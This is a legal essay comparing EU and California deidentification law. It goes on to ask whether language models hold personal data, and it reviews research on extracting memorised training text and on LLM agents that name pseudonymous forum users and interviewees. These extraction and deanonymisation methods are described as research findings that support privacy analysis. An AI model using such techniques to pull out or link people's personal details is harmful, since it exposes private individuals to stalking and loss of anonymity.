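| What must be true of the data | Nobody can reasonably link it to a consumer, computer or device | It cannot reasonably identify, describe or relate to a consumer, or be linked to one | It does not identify a consumer and is not reasonably linkable to one | Nobody can reasonably use it to infer something about a consumer, or link it to one |
| Safeguards | Reasonable measures | Technical safeguards and business processes that prohibit re-identification; processes against accidental release | Reasonable technical and administrative measures | Reasonable measures |
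| The holder's own conduct | Public promise not to try | No attempt | No attempt, and a public promise to keep the data deidentified | Public promise not to try, except as a test |
| Recipients | Contract forbids re-identification | No condition | Contract forbids re-identification | Contract imposes all the conditions |

The voters' text repeats the FTC's phrase about inferring information almost word for word. The FTC used the phrase to explain how confident a company must be after taking reasonable measures, whereas California uses it to describe the data itself and makes reasonable measures a separate condition. A company that was justifiably confident but wrong would have passed the FTC's first step, but its data may not be deidentified in California.

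### What "infer" and "reasonably" cover

The initiative defines inference as the derivation of "information, data, assumptions, or conclusions" from any source. That is broad enough to cover what the neighbour did in learning Marc's diagnosis from the Paris hospital's table without knowing which row was Marc's. If a California business published such a table, showing that nobody can find Marc's row would not be a sufficient defence. California's text is stricter on this point than Recital 26 of the GDPR, which does not mention inference.

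Taken literally, this test would also cover much useful research, as the Working Party's inference test would. The words "reasonably" and "particular consumer" narrow it somewhat. A finding that diabetes is common among older Parisians is about a group, whereas the neighbour's conclusion is about Marc. But the two are hard to distinguish when a pattern holds for nearly everyone in a small group, and the definition includes no rule for doing so.

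An inference can be personal information too, if a business uses it to build a profile of someone. In August 2026, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), which the 2020 initiative created, fined LocateSmarter, a data broker (a business that sells information about people it has no direct dealings with). In announcing the fine, CalPrivacy (2026) noted that the company's records included guesses about whether people were "litigious", and that California law protects such inferences.

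The definition does not explain "reasonably". Recital 26 lists cost, time and available technology as factors, but California's text lists none. DWT's 2019 complaint that the law has no measure of how difficult re-identification must be still holds. DWT advised businesses to get a data scientist's written opinion, but added that such an opinion does not guarantee protection from enforcement, whereas federal health privacy law formally accepts an expert's certification.

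The definition also does not specify whose ability to re-identify people counts. DWT wrote in 2019 that re-identification depends on "what everyone else knows", not on what the business knows. The wording of the 2020 initiative supports this. In the definition of research, voters added "by a business" to the passage on linking information to a consumer, but the definition of deidentified information has no such limit. The three conditions, however, apply to "the business that possesses the information", so one holder may meet them while another holder of the same file does not. California law can therefore take an outsider's abilities into account and still reach different results for different holders, a combination that the parties in the SRB case disputed for years.

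California's text is clearer than the EU's on singling out. A consumer is a California resident "however identified, including by any unique identifier". A unique identifier is a persistent identifier that can be used to recognise a consumer, a family or a linked device over time and across different services. Examples include cookies, customer numbers and a "unique pseudonym". An advertiser that recognises the same phone for months therefore holds personal information even if it never learns the owner's name. A code that a business creates for one file and then discards does not meet this definition, because nobody can use it to recognise anyone elsewhere.

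### Three conditions for the holder

Under the first condition, the business must take reasonable precautions so that nobody can connect the information to a consumer or a household. The reference to a household adds to the opening words of the definition, which mention only a particular consumer. Hourly electricity readings from a flat with four tenants may not reveal which of them was at home, but anyone who can match the readings to the address knows a good deal about all four.

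The second condition is a public commitment to keep the information deidentified and not to attempt to re-identify it. The business may attempt re-identification only to check whether its deidentification works, so the retailer can now run the Netflix attack on its own table. Auerbach, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, proposed a similar exception in 2013, during the debate about a "Do Not Track" standard for web browsers. Under that proposal, companies would promise not to re-identify data "except in order to test the soundness" of their work.

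The current law requires a business to commit publicly not to try to re-identify the data, which gives enforcers something to hold it to. Under the 2018 law, the business had to not try at all. If a company made the public commitment, secretly tried to re-identify its customers and failed, it would clearly have lost the exemption under the 2018 wording. Under the current wording, it could argue that it did make the commitment. A court might well reply that a promise the company never intended to keep is not a commitment, and the company would in any case have deceived the public.

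The third condition is the one that was tightened most compared with its models. The FTC and the 2019 bill would have had recipients promise not to re-identify the data. The text voters approved requires a contract that obliges recipients to comply with all the provisions of the definition, so each recipient must protect the data, make its own public commitment and put the same terms into its contracts with the next recipient.

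This contractual duty goes some way towards what Stalla-Bourdillon wants for Europe, where a recipient has no duty to protect data that is not personal in its hands. But it is weaker than a statutory duty, because the seller has to enforce the contract and may have little reason to. A consumer whom the recipient re-identifies is not a party to the contract, and the CCPA lets her sue only after certain data thefts.

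The third condition also makes it difficult to publish individual records. Netflix offered its file to anyone who wanted to enter the contest. A business covered by the CCPA would now need a contract with every person who downloads such a file, and copies would soon reach people who had not signed one.

### If one condition fails

Suppose a retailer has a table in which nobody could be re-identified, but it forgot to make the public promise. The table is not deidentified, because the definition requires all three conditions. Does that make it personal information?

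One could argue that the table is not personal information even without a promise. The statute defines personal information separately, and part of that definition covers information that someone could reasonably link to a consumer or household. A table that nobody can reasonably link to anyone falls outside that part. Similarly, the definition of biological profiling in CalPrivacy's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) excludes physical characteristics that "do not identify, and cannot reasonably be linked with" a consumer, and it sets no further conditions.

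The opposing argument starts from the first words of the definition of personal information, which covers information that "identifies, relates to, describes" a particular consumer. The word "reasonably" comes only later in the list. A row of purchases describes the customer who made them, even if nobody can tell who that is. On this reading, the row is personal information unless the exemption applies, so the missing promise matters. Records that describe no consumer, such as wind speeds, would need no promise, so the reading does not lead to absurd results.

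Each reading makes some of the words nearly redundant. On the first, a business with safe data could ignore the three conditions, and meeting them would not help a business with unsafe data. On the second, the later words about reasonable linking add little. California courts try to avoid interpretations that make words superfluous, and CalPrivacy relied on this principle in an unrelated case in June 2026. The agency would probably apply it here to preserve conditions that voters deliberately approved. No published decision settles the point. A careful business will make the promise, which is very easy, but a business that has already sold data without the required contracts cannot fix that as easily.

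The reverse case is simpler. No promise or contract can make information deidentified if someone can reasonably link it to a consumer.

### Totals, pseudonyms and the 50% line

Aggregate consumer information is also exempt and requires no promises or contracts. It concerns a group of consumers, contains no individual identities and is not reasonably linkable to any consumer or household, "including via a device". A set of individual records does not qualify, even if the records are deidentified, and some totals do not qualify either. If the invented shop published the number of customers by district, birth year and purchase, one line would show a single buyer of nicotine patches from Harbour born in 1951. Anyone with the rowing club's list could identify that buyer as Ewa.

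California defines pseudonymisation almost as the GDPR does, but a business gains little by pseudonymising data. The term matters chiefly in the definition of research. A business that collects customers' information for another purpose and later uses it for research must make it "pseudonymized and deidentified", or deidentified and aggregate. The rest of the passage repeats the wording and safeguards of the 2018 definition of deidentified information, but adds exceptions for re-identification that the research requires. The business must therefore satisfy both the current definition and much of the old one.

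The statute comes closest to a numerical threshold in its definition of a "probabilistic identifier", which is the identification of a consumer or a consumer's device with a certainty of "more probable than not". Probabilistic identifiers are one kind of unique identifier. If Ewa is the only Harbour resident born in 1951, the match with the rowing club's list identifies her. If there are two such residents, each has a 50% chance of being the customer, which is just short of "more probable than not". Sweeney's match for Governor Weld, with a 77% chance of being correct, would be well above that threshold.

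A 50% or lower chance of identifying a consumer is not enough to make data deidentified. The phrase "more probable than not" determines what counts as an identifier, but whether data is deidentified depends on whether anyone can reasonably link it to a consumer. In a table of 10,000 rows that each fit exactly two people, no single guess is more likely than not to be right, but an attacker who guesses for every row will be right about 5,000 times. Under the EU's test, a risk of that size could hardly count as insignificant.

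### A ban on re-identifying patients

For health records, California went further and prohibited re-identification itself. Section 1798.148 of the California Civil Code, in force since 25 September 2020, covers patient information that has been deidentified under the federal health privacy rules and that the CCPA otherwise exempts. The ban applies to any "business or other person", including people whom the rest of the CCPA does not reach, such as a university employee or a neighbour. It also covers attempts at re-identification, whether by statistics, software or "other means".

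The ban on re-identification has five exceptions. Doctors, hospitals and insurers covered by the federal rules may re-identify patients for treatment, payment and their own operations. Re-identification is also allowed for public health work, for research under the federal rules on human subjects, and where another law requires it. The holder of the data may also hire someone to test how well it is deidentified, if the contract bans any other use and requires the tester to return or destroy whatever is re-identified. An outsider who buys a hospital dataset and re-identifies patients to expose its weaknesses, without the holder's agreement and outside regulated research, would break the law.

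Since January 2021, contracts to sell or license such data must also state that it contains deidentified patient information and that re-identification is prohibited. The buyer or licensee may share the data only under terms that are at least as strict. These rules apply if either party lives or does business in California.

California's ban on reidentifying patient data bears on a question that *Breyer* left open in Europe, whether a legal prohibition is enough to rule out a means of identification. Even with the ban in place, California requires patient records to meet the deidentification standard, so the ban serves as an added deterrent. The CCPA has no similar ban for purchases, journeys or browsing histories. Someone who finds a retailer's deidentified table online and has signed no contract may try to identify the customers, although a business that succeeds will then hold personal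 information.

### One purchase table under both laws

A retailer with shops in California and France wants to sell an analytics firm a table of purchases by 50,000 customers. For each purchase, the table lists the date, the postcode and the product. A hash computed with a public formula replaces the customer's email address. The firm will use the table for its own market reports. It also has a list of two million email addresses from earlier work, and 30,000 of them belong to the retailer's customers.

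1. **Can anyone identify the customers?** The firm can hash its two million addresses in seconds and compare the results with the codes in the table. It will find all 30,000 customers on its list, or 60% of the table, with practically no errors.
2. **What is the table under the GDPR?** It is personal data for the retailer, which can compute the same codes from its own customer list. It is also personal data for the firm, because the firm has an easy means of identification, whether or not it intends to use it.
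3. **What is the table under the CCPA?** It is personal information for both, because they can reasonably link it to particular consumers. A hashed email is also a good example of a unique pseudonym. Every company that applies the same formula to the same address gets the same code, so it can recognise a customer from one shop to another without knowing the address.
4. **What must the retailer do?** For its French customers it needs a legal ground before the sale and must have named the firm, or at least the type of recipient, when it collected the data. In California the transaction is a sale of personal information. The retailer must give notice and leave out customers who have objected, but it needs prior consent only for those under 16. The firm, in turn, may not resell the information unless the customers have received explicit notice and a chance to object.

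So far, the two laws classify the table the same way but differ in how much they require. They classify it differently if the retailer prepares the data better. Suppose the retailer replaces each hash with a random code used only for this table, destroys the list linking codes to customers, removes the postcodes, and gives only the month of each purchase. The firm has no other information about what these people bought.

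The retailer still has its sales records, so if only one customer bought a tent, a desk lamp and three cookery books in March, it can find her in the table by comparing purchases. Under the GDPR, the table therefore probably remains personal data for the retailer, which would then need a legal ground for the sale and have to tell its French customers about it. Under the SRB judgment, the table may not be personal data for the firm, in which case the GDPR imposes no duties on the firm.

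In California the retailer has a good argument that the table is deidentified even while the retailer itself holds it. It can keep the staff who prepare the table away from the sales records, promise publicly not to match the two, and bind the firm by contract. The definition seems to cover holders that could re-identify people if they tried, since otherwise the promise would serve no purpose. A strict regulator could reply that a retailer with the original records can always make the link, so the table does not meet the opening words of the definition. If the retailer is right, its Californian customers cannot stop the sale.

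| Table sold | Retailer, GDPR | Firm, GDPR | Retailer, CCPA | Firm, CCPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed emails, dates, postcodes | Personal data | Personal data | Personal information; customers can object to the sale | Personal information; limits on resale |
| Random codes, months only | Probably still personal data | Probably not personal data | Probably deidentified, if it meets all three conditions | Deidentified, and bound by contract |

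For the second table, the retailer keeps all its duties under European law and the firm has none. California may exempt both from most of the CCPA, but it holds both to promises not to re-identify the data. If the retailer forgets the contract, it loses the California exemption, however harmless the table is. In Europe, the firm's position would still depend on whether it could realistically re-identify people, and a contract is at most one piece of evidence about that.

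### What the authorities have done

The version of CalPrivacy's regulations in force since 1 January 2026 does not include "deidentified" among its definitions and has no section on the subject, so a business has only the statute for guidance. A change does not seem close. None of the papers listed in CalPrivacy's *November 5 – 6, 2026 Board Meeting* mentions deidentification in its title, and the preliminary rulemaking named in the titles concerns friction and notices.

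Enforcement has concentrated on other duties. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) counted three CCPA actions in the first quarter of 2026, against Disney, Ford and the ticketing company PlayOn Sports, all concerning customers' ability to opt out of the sale of their information. Most cases listed up to August in CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* involve data brokers under a separate law, the Delete Act, which requires them to register.

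The fines that autumn were larger but concerned the same subject. According to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), the delivery company had falsely stated that it did not sell or share personal information, and had ignored browser signals that users wanted to opt out. A week later the car rental company Hertz had to pay $1.55 million, also over opt-outs, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). As of late November 2026, neither the agency nor the Attorney General was known to have brought an action that depended on whether a business had properly deidentified its data.

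WinR Data, an Australian company, offers "identity resolution" and "linkage", which connect scattered records to the people they concern. CalPrivacy's *WinR Data PTY Ltd Order and Stipulated Final Order* (2026) fined the company $12,200 for registering under an incomplete name and wrongly reporting sales to a foreign adversary. The order does not discuss how the company links records or whether its clients supply data they regard as deidentified.

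One court judgment, against General Motors, has used the definition. The California Attorney General accused the company of illegally selling the location and driving data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, and the company agreed to pay $12.75 million. The Napa Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) adopts the definition in section 1798.140(m). Unless drivers consent, General Motors may share their location, braking and speeding data with other companies for research and product development only if the data is deidentified, and may not share it for marketing at all.

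The parties agreed on the judgment without a trial, so the court did not decide what "reasonably" means or whether anyone can deidentify a record of someone's journeys. It is doubtful that anyone can, since a few points in place and time single out most people. For four years, General Motors must report yearly to the authorities on its handling of driving data, but it may limit the reports to activities that require consent. Sharing deidentified data for research does not require consent, so the company need not report on how it deidentifies that data.

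## Are AI models themselves personal data?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no records that somebody could open and read, unlike the Netflix ratings, the comments Deloitte received and General Motors' driving data. Its developer gathers an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts well how a text continues. The developer can then delete the text and keep the numbers. If the numbers are personal data, a company in the EU needs a legal ground even to store or sell a model, and the people in the training text may be able to demand changes to the model.

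### How a model can hold a phone number

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually shorter than a word. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights mostly capture general patterns, for example that the name of a place often follows "born in". But a model can also learn to predict one particular passage almost perfectly, which researchers call memorisation.

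Suppose Ewa, the customer from Harbour in the invented shop, once posted her ten-digit phone number on a forum. A model that has learned only what phone numbers look like gives each correct digit a chance of about one in ten, so it would complete her name with her number about once in ten billion attempts. If training has raised the chance for each digit to 80%, the model gets all ten digits right in about 11% of attempts (0.8^10). The model doesn't contain a list with her number in it, but anyone who enters Ewa's name two dozen times will probably see the number among the answers.

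Researchers call it extraction when someone gets a model to reproduce its training text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses memorisation more broadly, for whatever one could reconstruct by examining the model in any way. A successful extraction therefore proves memorisation, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because a better attack might work. Rare texts matter most for privacy. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) adopts a definition under which a text is "k-eidetic memorized" if someone can extract it and it appears in at most k training documents. Ewa's number appears in only one, so it would be 1-eidetic memorized if someone could extract it.

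Membership inference means trying to find out whether a text was in a model's training data without extracting the text. Models usually predict their training texts better than new ones, so the attacker compares how well the model predicts the text with how well it predicts similar texts that were not in its training data. If a model were trained only on the records of an HIV clinic, learning that Ewa's record was among them would reveal a probable diagnosis, whereas learning that it was in the training data of a model trained on much of the web would reveal little. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that such attacks cannot prove that a developer used someone's data, because nobody can observe how the same model would have behaved without it. The technique is more useful for picking out, from many generated texts, the ones that probably come from the training data.

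### What researchers have extracted

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate hundreds of thousands of texts. They used membership inference to select 1,800 that were likely to come from the training data, and confirmed that 604 matched it word for word. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, including details that had appeared in only one training document. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to output training text, and they extracted thousands of passages for about $200 in queries.

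More recent work is more careful about what counts as a leak. For *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, an email header with empty "From", "To" and "Subject" lines 5,000 times. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron, which are in the model's training text. The attack required no special knowledge or access. The researchers could confirm the addresses because they had the training text, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models.

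Without such a check, a count of leaks is weak evidence of memorisation. A model asked to continue "please send an email to" will nearly always produce something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists. The address may even be real without having been memorised, since many employers build addresses from first and last names. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) studies this problem in several languages, using training texts in which each name has one email address and one phone number, to distinguish memorised details from those produced by cues in the prompt.

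What the attacker already knows also matters. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) collected 3,333 email addresses and 4,503 phone numbers from a public training collection and tried two kinds of prompt. One repeats the words that came before the address or number in the training text, and the other only names the person. Earlier work had found that the first kind extracts more. That is mildly reassuring, because a stranger who wants Ewa's number is likely to know her name but not the sentence in which she posted it.

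Commercial models can also reveal memorised text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers tested four of them and usually obtained near-verbatim text from at least part of a book's first chapter, after which the output often diverged from the original. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 did this without a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Well-known books appear many times in training data, so the same models may not reveal a number posted only once. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Still, the experiment weakens any claim that a commercial developer's safeguards reliably stop a model from revealing memorised text.

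### The Hamburg paper

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models contain no personal data. A model processes the name "Mia Müller" as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the token "Mü" also appears in "Mühe", the German word for effort. The model's weights capture how likely one token is to follow another in a given context, which the authority considers information about language rather than about Mia Müller.

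The authority rejected a comparison with encryption because no key can restore a model's training data the way the right key restores an encrypted file in full. It also compared models with the data in the Court of Justice's judgments, such as IP addresses, vehicle numbers and consent strings, each of which points to a particular person or thing. Since weights lack such a link, the authority concluded that they do not "relate" to anyone and that a holder's means of identification do not matter.

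The Hamburg data protection authority did not accept that extraction attacks make a model personal data. It argued that a model's output can match the training data by coincidence, and that checking this requires access to the training data. It also argued that attacks take so much expertise and time that they are arguably disproportionate under the test in *Breyer*, and that bypassing safeguards may be a crime in Germany. It dismissed the $200 price of the attack on ChatGPT because that covered only the queries, 25 million by its count, and left out the researchers' labour and the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

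This view suited companies, because anyone could store a model without a legal ground and use one even if its developer had trained it unlawfully. People could demand that a company disclose, correct or erase personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they had no such rights over the model itself. Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

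The argument from tokens proves too much, because it would also apply to ordinary digital text, whose characters mean nothing individually, and to compressed files, which don't contain the original sentences. What matters is whether somebody can get the information back. Computer scientists reason that a long, unique passage that comes out of a model must have been in it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* quotes the scholars Cooper and Grimmelmann, who place such text in the model's parameters: "There is nowhere else it could be." It also doesn't matter that nobody can restore all the training data, because a single phone number is enough to be personal data.

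The argument that extraction takes too much effort is also weak. In *OC v Commission*, the Court considered about an hour of searching proportionate, and prompting a model with a blank email header takes less skill. Researchers need the training data to prove a leak, but a stalker who gets a number for Ewa can check it by calling. The authority's best point is that some apparent leaks are lucky guesses.

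The law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position. In its view, a model contains only the few personal details it memorised because they occurred often. It considers these details pseudonymised, with the prompt as the key, and whether anyone is likely to use that key depends on the application. This resembles the relative approach the Court later took in the SRB case. But the SRB kept its key secret, whereas the key to Ewa's number may be her name, which everyone she knows has. Carlini's GPT-2 results also show that a model can memorise details that do not occur often.

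### The EDPB's two likelihoods

In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta, asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position because the national authorities had none. The board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, issued that December, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities must examine each one.

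Some models are never anonymous, such as one that a developer has tuned to imitate a person's voice. In other models, the board wrote, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects from which someone can recover it. Information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read, which answers Hamburg's argument about tokens.

A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant, considering all means reasonably likely to be used:

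1. that someone extracts personal data from the training set directly from the model;
2. that someone obtains such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject". On a strict reading, a model is not anonymous even if the only personal data it has memorised is Ewa's number. The likelihood of extracting data from the model itself matters most when outsiders can get the weights. A filter that removes phone numbers from a chatbot's answers makes it less likely that queries will reveal them, but it doesn't stop someone who runs a copy of the model without the filter. The board therefore expects tougher testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

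The developer has to provide the evidence, and the board listed what authorities may look at:

- **Data:** which sources the developer chose or excluded, and whether it removed personal data before training.
- **Training:** whether it used methods that discourage memorisation, above all differential privacy.
- **Tests:** how often and how well it tested the model against known attacks, including membership inference and the reproduction of training text.
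- **Documents:** risk assessments, the advice of the data protection officer, the web addresses of sources, and reports of who ran the tests and with what results.

None of these is conclusive, because passing a test is evidence only of resistance to that attack. The board also mentions the ratio of training data to parameters, which shows why more than one kind of evidence is necessary. Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The model can have stored only a small fraction of that text, but the ratio doesn't show whether that fraction includes Ewa's number.

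If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer's measures work, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Narayanan and Shmatikov had recommended this kind of burden of proof for published datasets. It is hard to meet for models because nobody can test them against attacks that don't exist yet.

### When the training was unlawful

The board distinguished three situations in which a developer trained a model on personal data without a legal ground.

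| Who uses the model afterwards | Does it still hold personal data? | What follows for the later use |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Authorities decide case by case. If the developer relies on its legitimate interests, the unlawful training counts against it |
| Another company | Yes | The company must have checked the model's origin, for example whether a court or authority found a violation, or whether the data came from a breach |
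| Either | No, because the developer made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not affect it |

In all three situations, authorities can act against the training itself. They can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to delete some or all of the dataset, or the model. The measure must be proportionate, and an authority may take into account that the developer could retrain the model instead.

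Under the third row, a developer has an incentive to train first and prove anonymity later, at the risk of a fine. Some national laws may prevent this. The board noted that Italy's data protection code bars the use of unlawfully processed data.

For the second row, Hamburg's data protection authority later objected that a company can hardly show that a large language model was lawfully trained, because nobody can fully document training text taken from the open web. The objection is fair if the company must prove lawfulness, but checking for an adverse court ruling is not difficult.

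### After the opinion

At a court hearing on 22 May 2025, the head of the Hamburg authority dropped its earlier view that models hold no personal data, according to *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025). A consumer organisation had asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training its Llama models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Pesch, a German law professor, relies on two people who were at the hearing, one of them on the plaintiff's side. The official minutes record only that the authority made a statement.

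The next day the court refused to stop Meta, as heise online's *Urgent decision* reports. It accepted Meta's legitimate interests as a legal ground, which it would not have needed to consider if the training had involved no personal data. But the ruling came in summary proceedings and, as Pesch points out, does not mention Llama, so it is poor evidence on whether the finished model holds personal data. Pesch thought a feature such as voice transcription might leak nothing, but that people would very probably extract training data from Llama itself. In August a court in Schleswig dismissed a second application against Meta because it saw no urgency.

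Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, agreed with the board's view of the technology. It stated that models can reproduce personal information from their training data both verbatim and in substance, and opened a public consultation (BfDI, 2025). That summer, Pesch (2025) listed several German legal scholars who had rejected Hamburg's view, some of them before Hamburg's paper appeared.

Hamburg's authority (HmbBfDI) confirmed in its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, that the board's opinion had replaced its own theses. But it kept part of its earlier reasoning. It compares a model to an engine and the chatbot around it to the vehicle, and it still concentrates on the chatbot because it thinks most of the risk to people arises there. In October 2025 it finished examining LLMoin, a chatbot for the city's civil servants, and judged the filters and instructions sufficient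 to limit extraction, partly because only staff can use the system.

### California's AB 1008

Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) treated the Hamburg paper as a sign that the US and EU might diverge. Three days after the article, California's legislature passed *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), which contradicts the Hamburg paper. The bill, in force since January 2025, amends the CCPA to specify that personal information can exist in various formats. These include paper, ordinary files and "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

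A company can therefore no longer argue that weights are the wrong kind of thing to be personal information. But the clause only establishes that personal information "can" exist in an AI system, and the ordinary definition still determines whether it does. The clause also refers to systems, not models, and a chatbot that looks up Ewa's number on the web is capable of outputting it even if the model memorised nothing. It sets no minimum likelihood either, so outputting the number once in a million attempts might count, though courts could borrow the word "reasonably" from the definition of deidentified information.

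The largest difference from the EU is that California's definition of personal information excludes publicly available information, including what a business reasonably believes the consumer lawfully made available to the general public. Much of the web text that developers train models on falls under this exclusion. The GDPR has no such exception, so a phone number on an open forum remains personal data.

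### Ewa asks for deletion

Suppose Ewa discovers that a chatbot gives out her phone number and asks the company to delete it. Under the Hamburg data protection authority's 2024 view, her right to erasure would cover only the chatbot's inputs and outputs. If the model is not anonymous under the European Data Protection Board's test, she can also request erasure from the model itself, provided that one of the GDPR's grounds for erasure applies, such as unlawful processing.

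The company could block the number. In Hamburg's LLMoin, software detects what a request is about and checks a list of people who have asked for correction or erasure or have objected to the use of their data. Such a filter is cheap and quick, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and the company has to keep Ewa's details on a list to suppress them.

The company could edit the model's weights. *Private Memorization Editing* proposes using what a model has memorised to protect the people concerned. Hamburg's data protection authority warned in 2024 that adjusting particular parameters endangers the whole model. Even if the editing works, the company can only show that known attacks no longer retrieve the number.

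The developer could retrain the model without her post. This is the surest method, but it is disproportionate to a single request, and authorities must consider proportionality before ordering it. If the developer has published the weights, none of this changes the copies others have downloaded.

In California, Ewa would probably have no claim, because she posted the number publicly and the right to deletion covers only information that the business collected from the consumer. She would have a better case if she had typed the number into the chatbot and the company had trained its next model on users' conversations. The number would then be personal information that the company collected from her, and AB 1008 would prevent the company from arguing that a model is not a file. But CalPrivacy's regulations allow a business to deidentify information instead of erasing it, so the dispute would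 then be about whether the model is deidentified.

The model would have to pass the same test as any other data, and the company would have to meet the same three conditions. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can meet the condition on contracts fairly easily, because its customers receive only answers. A company that publishes the weights would face the same obstacle as a business that published a file like Netflix's. Neither law counts a model as personal data merely because someone can use it to identify people in other data, as researchers did in the 2026 experiments.

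A claim of anonymity is more plausible for a narrow model that few people can reach. A Fraunhofer research institute is training video surveillance software for Hamburg's police on footage from two city squares, to detect movements that suggest danger. The institute told Hamburg's data protection authority that the models store only abstract parameters, and that reconstructing the footage is practically impossible because the footage makes up a tiny part of the training data. The authority had no serious objections. Its account doesn't mention extraction tests, which are among the evidence that authorities should look for under the board's opinion.

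## The 2026 experiments: language models that name pseudonymous users

A language model can also help to identify people in data that its developer never saw. Older attacks needed tables. The Netflix method, for example, compares columns of films, star ratings and dates, which a forum post doesn't have. An investigator could read someone's posts, collect the clues and look for the person, but that took hours, so hardly anyone did it to ordinary users, and people who wrote under pseudonyms relied on this.

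In 2023, Staab, Vero and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal traits such as location, age or sex from Reddit comments almost as accurately as people could, and far more cheaply, as they recount in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2025). One commenter remembered walking past "this left shark thing" after final exams. The comment mentions no town, but the "left shark" was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so a well-informed reader can infer where the commenter lived. Many people live in Glendale, though, so a trait like this only narrows the search.

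### From forum posts to a name

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had language models identify pseudonymous users by name. To know the right answers in advance, they collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own public professional profiles on LinkedIn. A model summarised each user's posts and removed anything that would identify the person in a single search, such as names, personal websites and account handles. It left in employers, universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The researchers then passed the summary to an agent, a language model that can search the web and choose what to look up next.

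The agent named 226 of the 338 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name in nearly all the other cases. Its precision was 90%, and its recall, the share of findable people it named correctly, was 67%. It did less well in two small tests on Reddit, where it correctly named 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong answers, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with one wrong. Many of the career posts discussed general software questions and hardly mentioned the writer's employer or projects.

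Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so the 338 attempts on Hacker News users cost between $338 and $1,352, or about $1.50 to $6 for each of the 226 correct names. The same calculation gives $4 to $16 per correct name for the career posts. The cost of a correct name is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, each correct name would cost $100 to $400. These figures exclude the work of building the system and checking its answers.

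The 67% figure is probably far too high for people who try to stay hidden. Everyone in the test had linked their account to their identity, and such people may share details more freely than someone trying to hide. Removing their names afterwards does not change this. The researchers acknowledged that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. For ethical reasons they did not try the attack on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit users, so the test did not measure how often it would succeed against them.

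### The redacted interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI system had asked professionals how they used AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of whom seemed to mention published work. An agent searched for publications that fitted their descriptions and rated its confidence in each match. Li checked the seven highest-rated matches by hand and accepted six. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, but a co-authored paper only narrows the candidates to its authors.

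Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But in the interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer had told people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed to you". Under the GDPR, consent can be a legal ground for publishing personal data, but it does not make the data anonymous.

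Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists, and it named 11. The researchers rejected two of the names because they contradicted something in the transcript, and judged the other nine correct. They could not confirm the nine, since Anthropic has not published who took part. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found six scientists but could not tell whether they were the same six that Li found.

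Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. It accepted a name only if the agent arrived at it in at least three of four separate runs, which left 43 names, or 3.4%. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but an agent can also make the same mistake four times, for example if someone else in the same field has a better website than the interviewee.

To test agents against known answers, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on web pages about real people. These people had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users say who they are and invite questions. The transcripts left out names and the titles of the people's own works, but the five best set-ups each still named 47% to 48% of them. For most models, high confidence was also a good sign that an answer was correct. In six set-ups, 89% to 97% of the answers rated highly confident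 were right.

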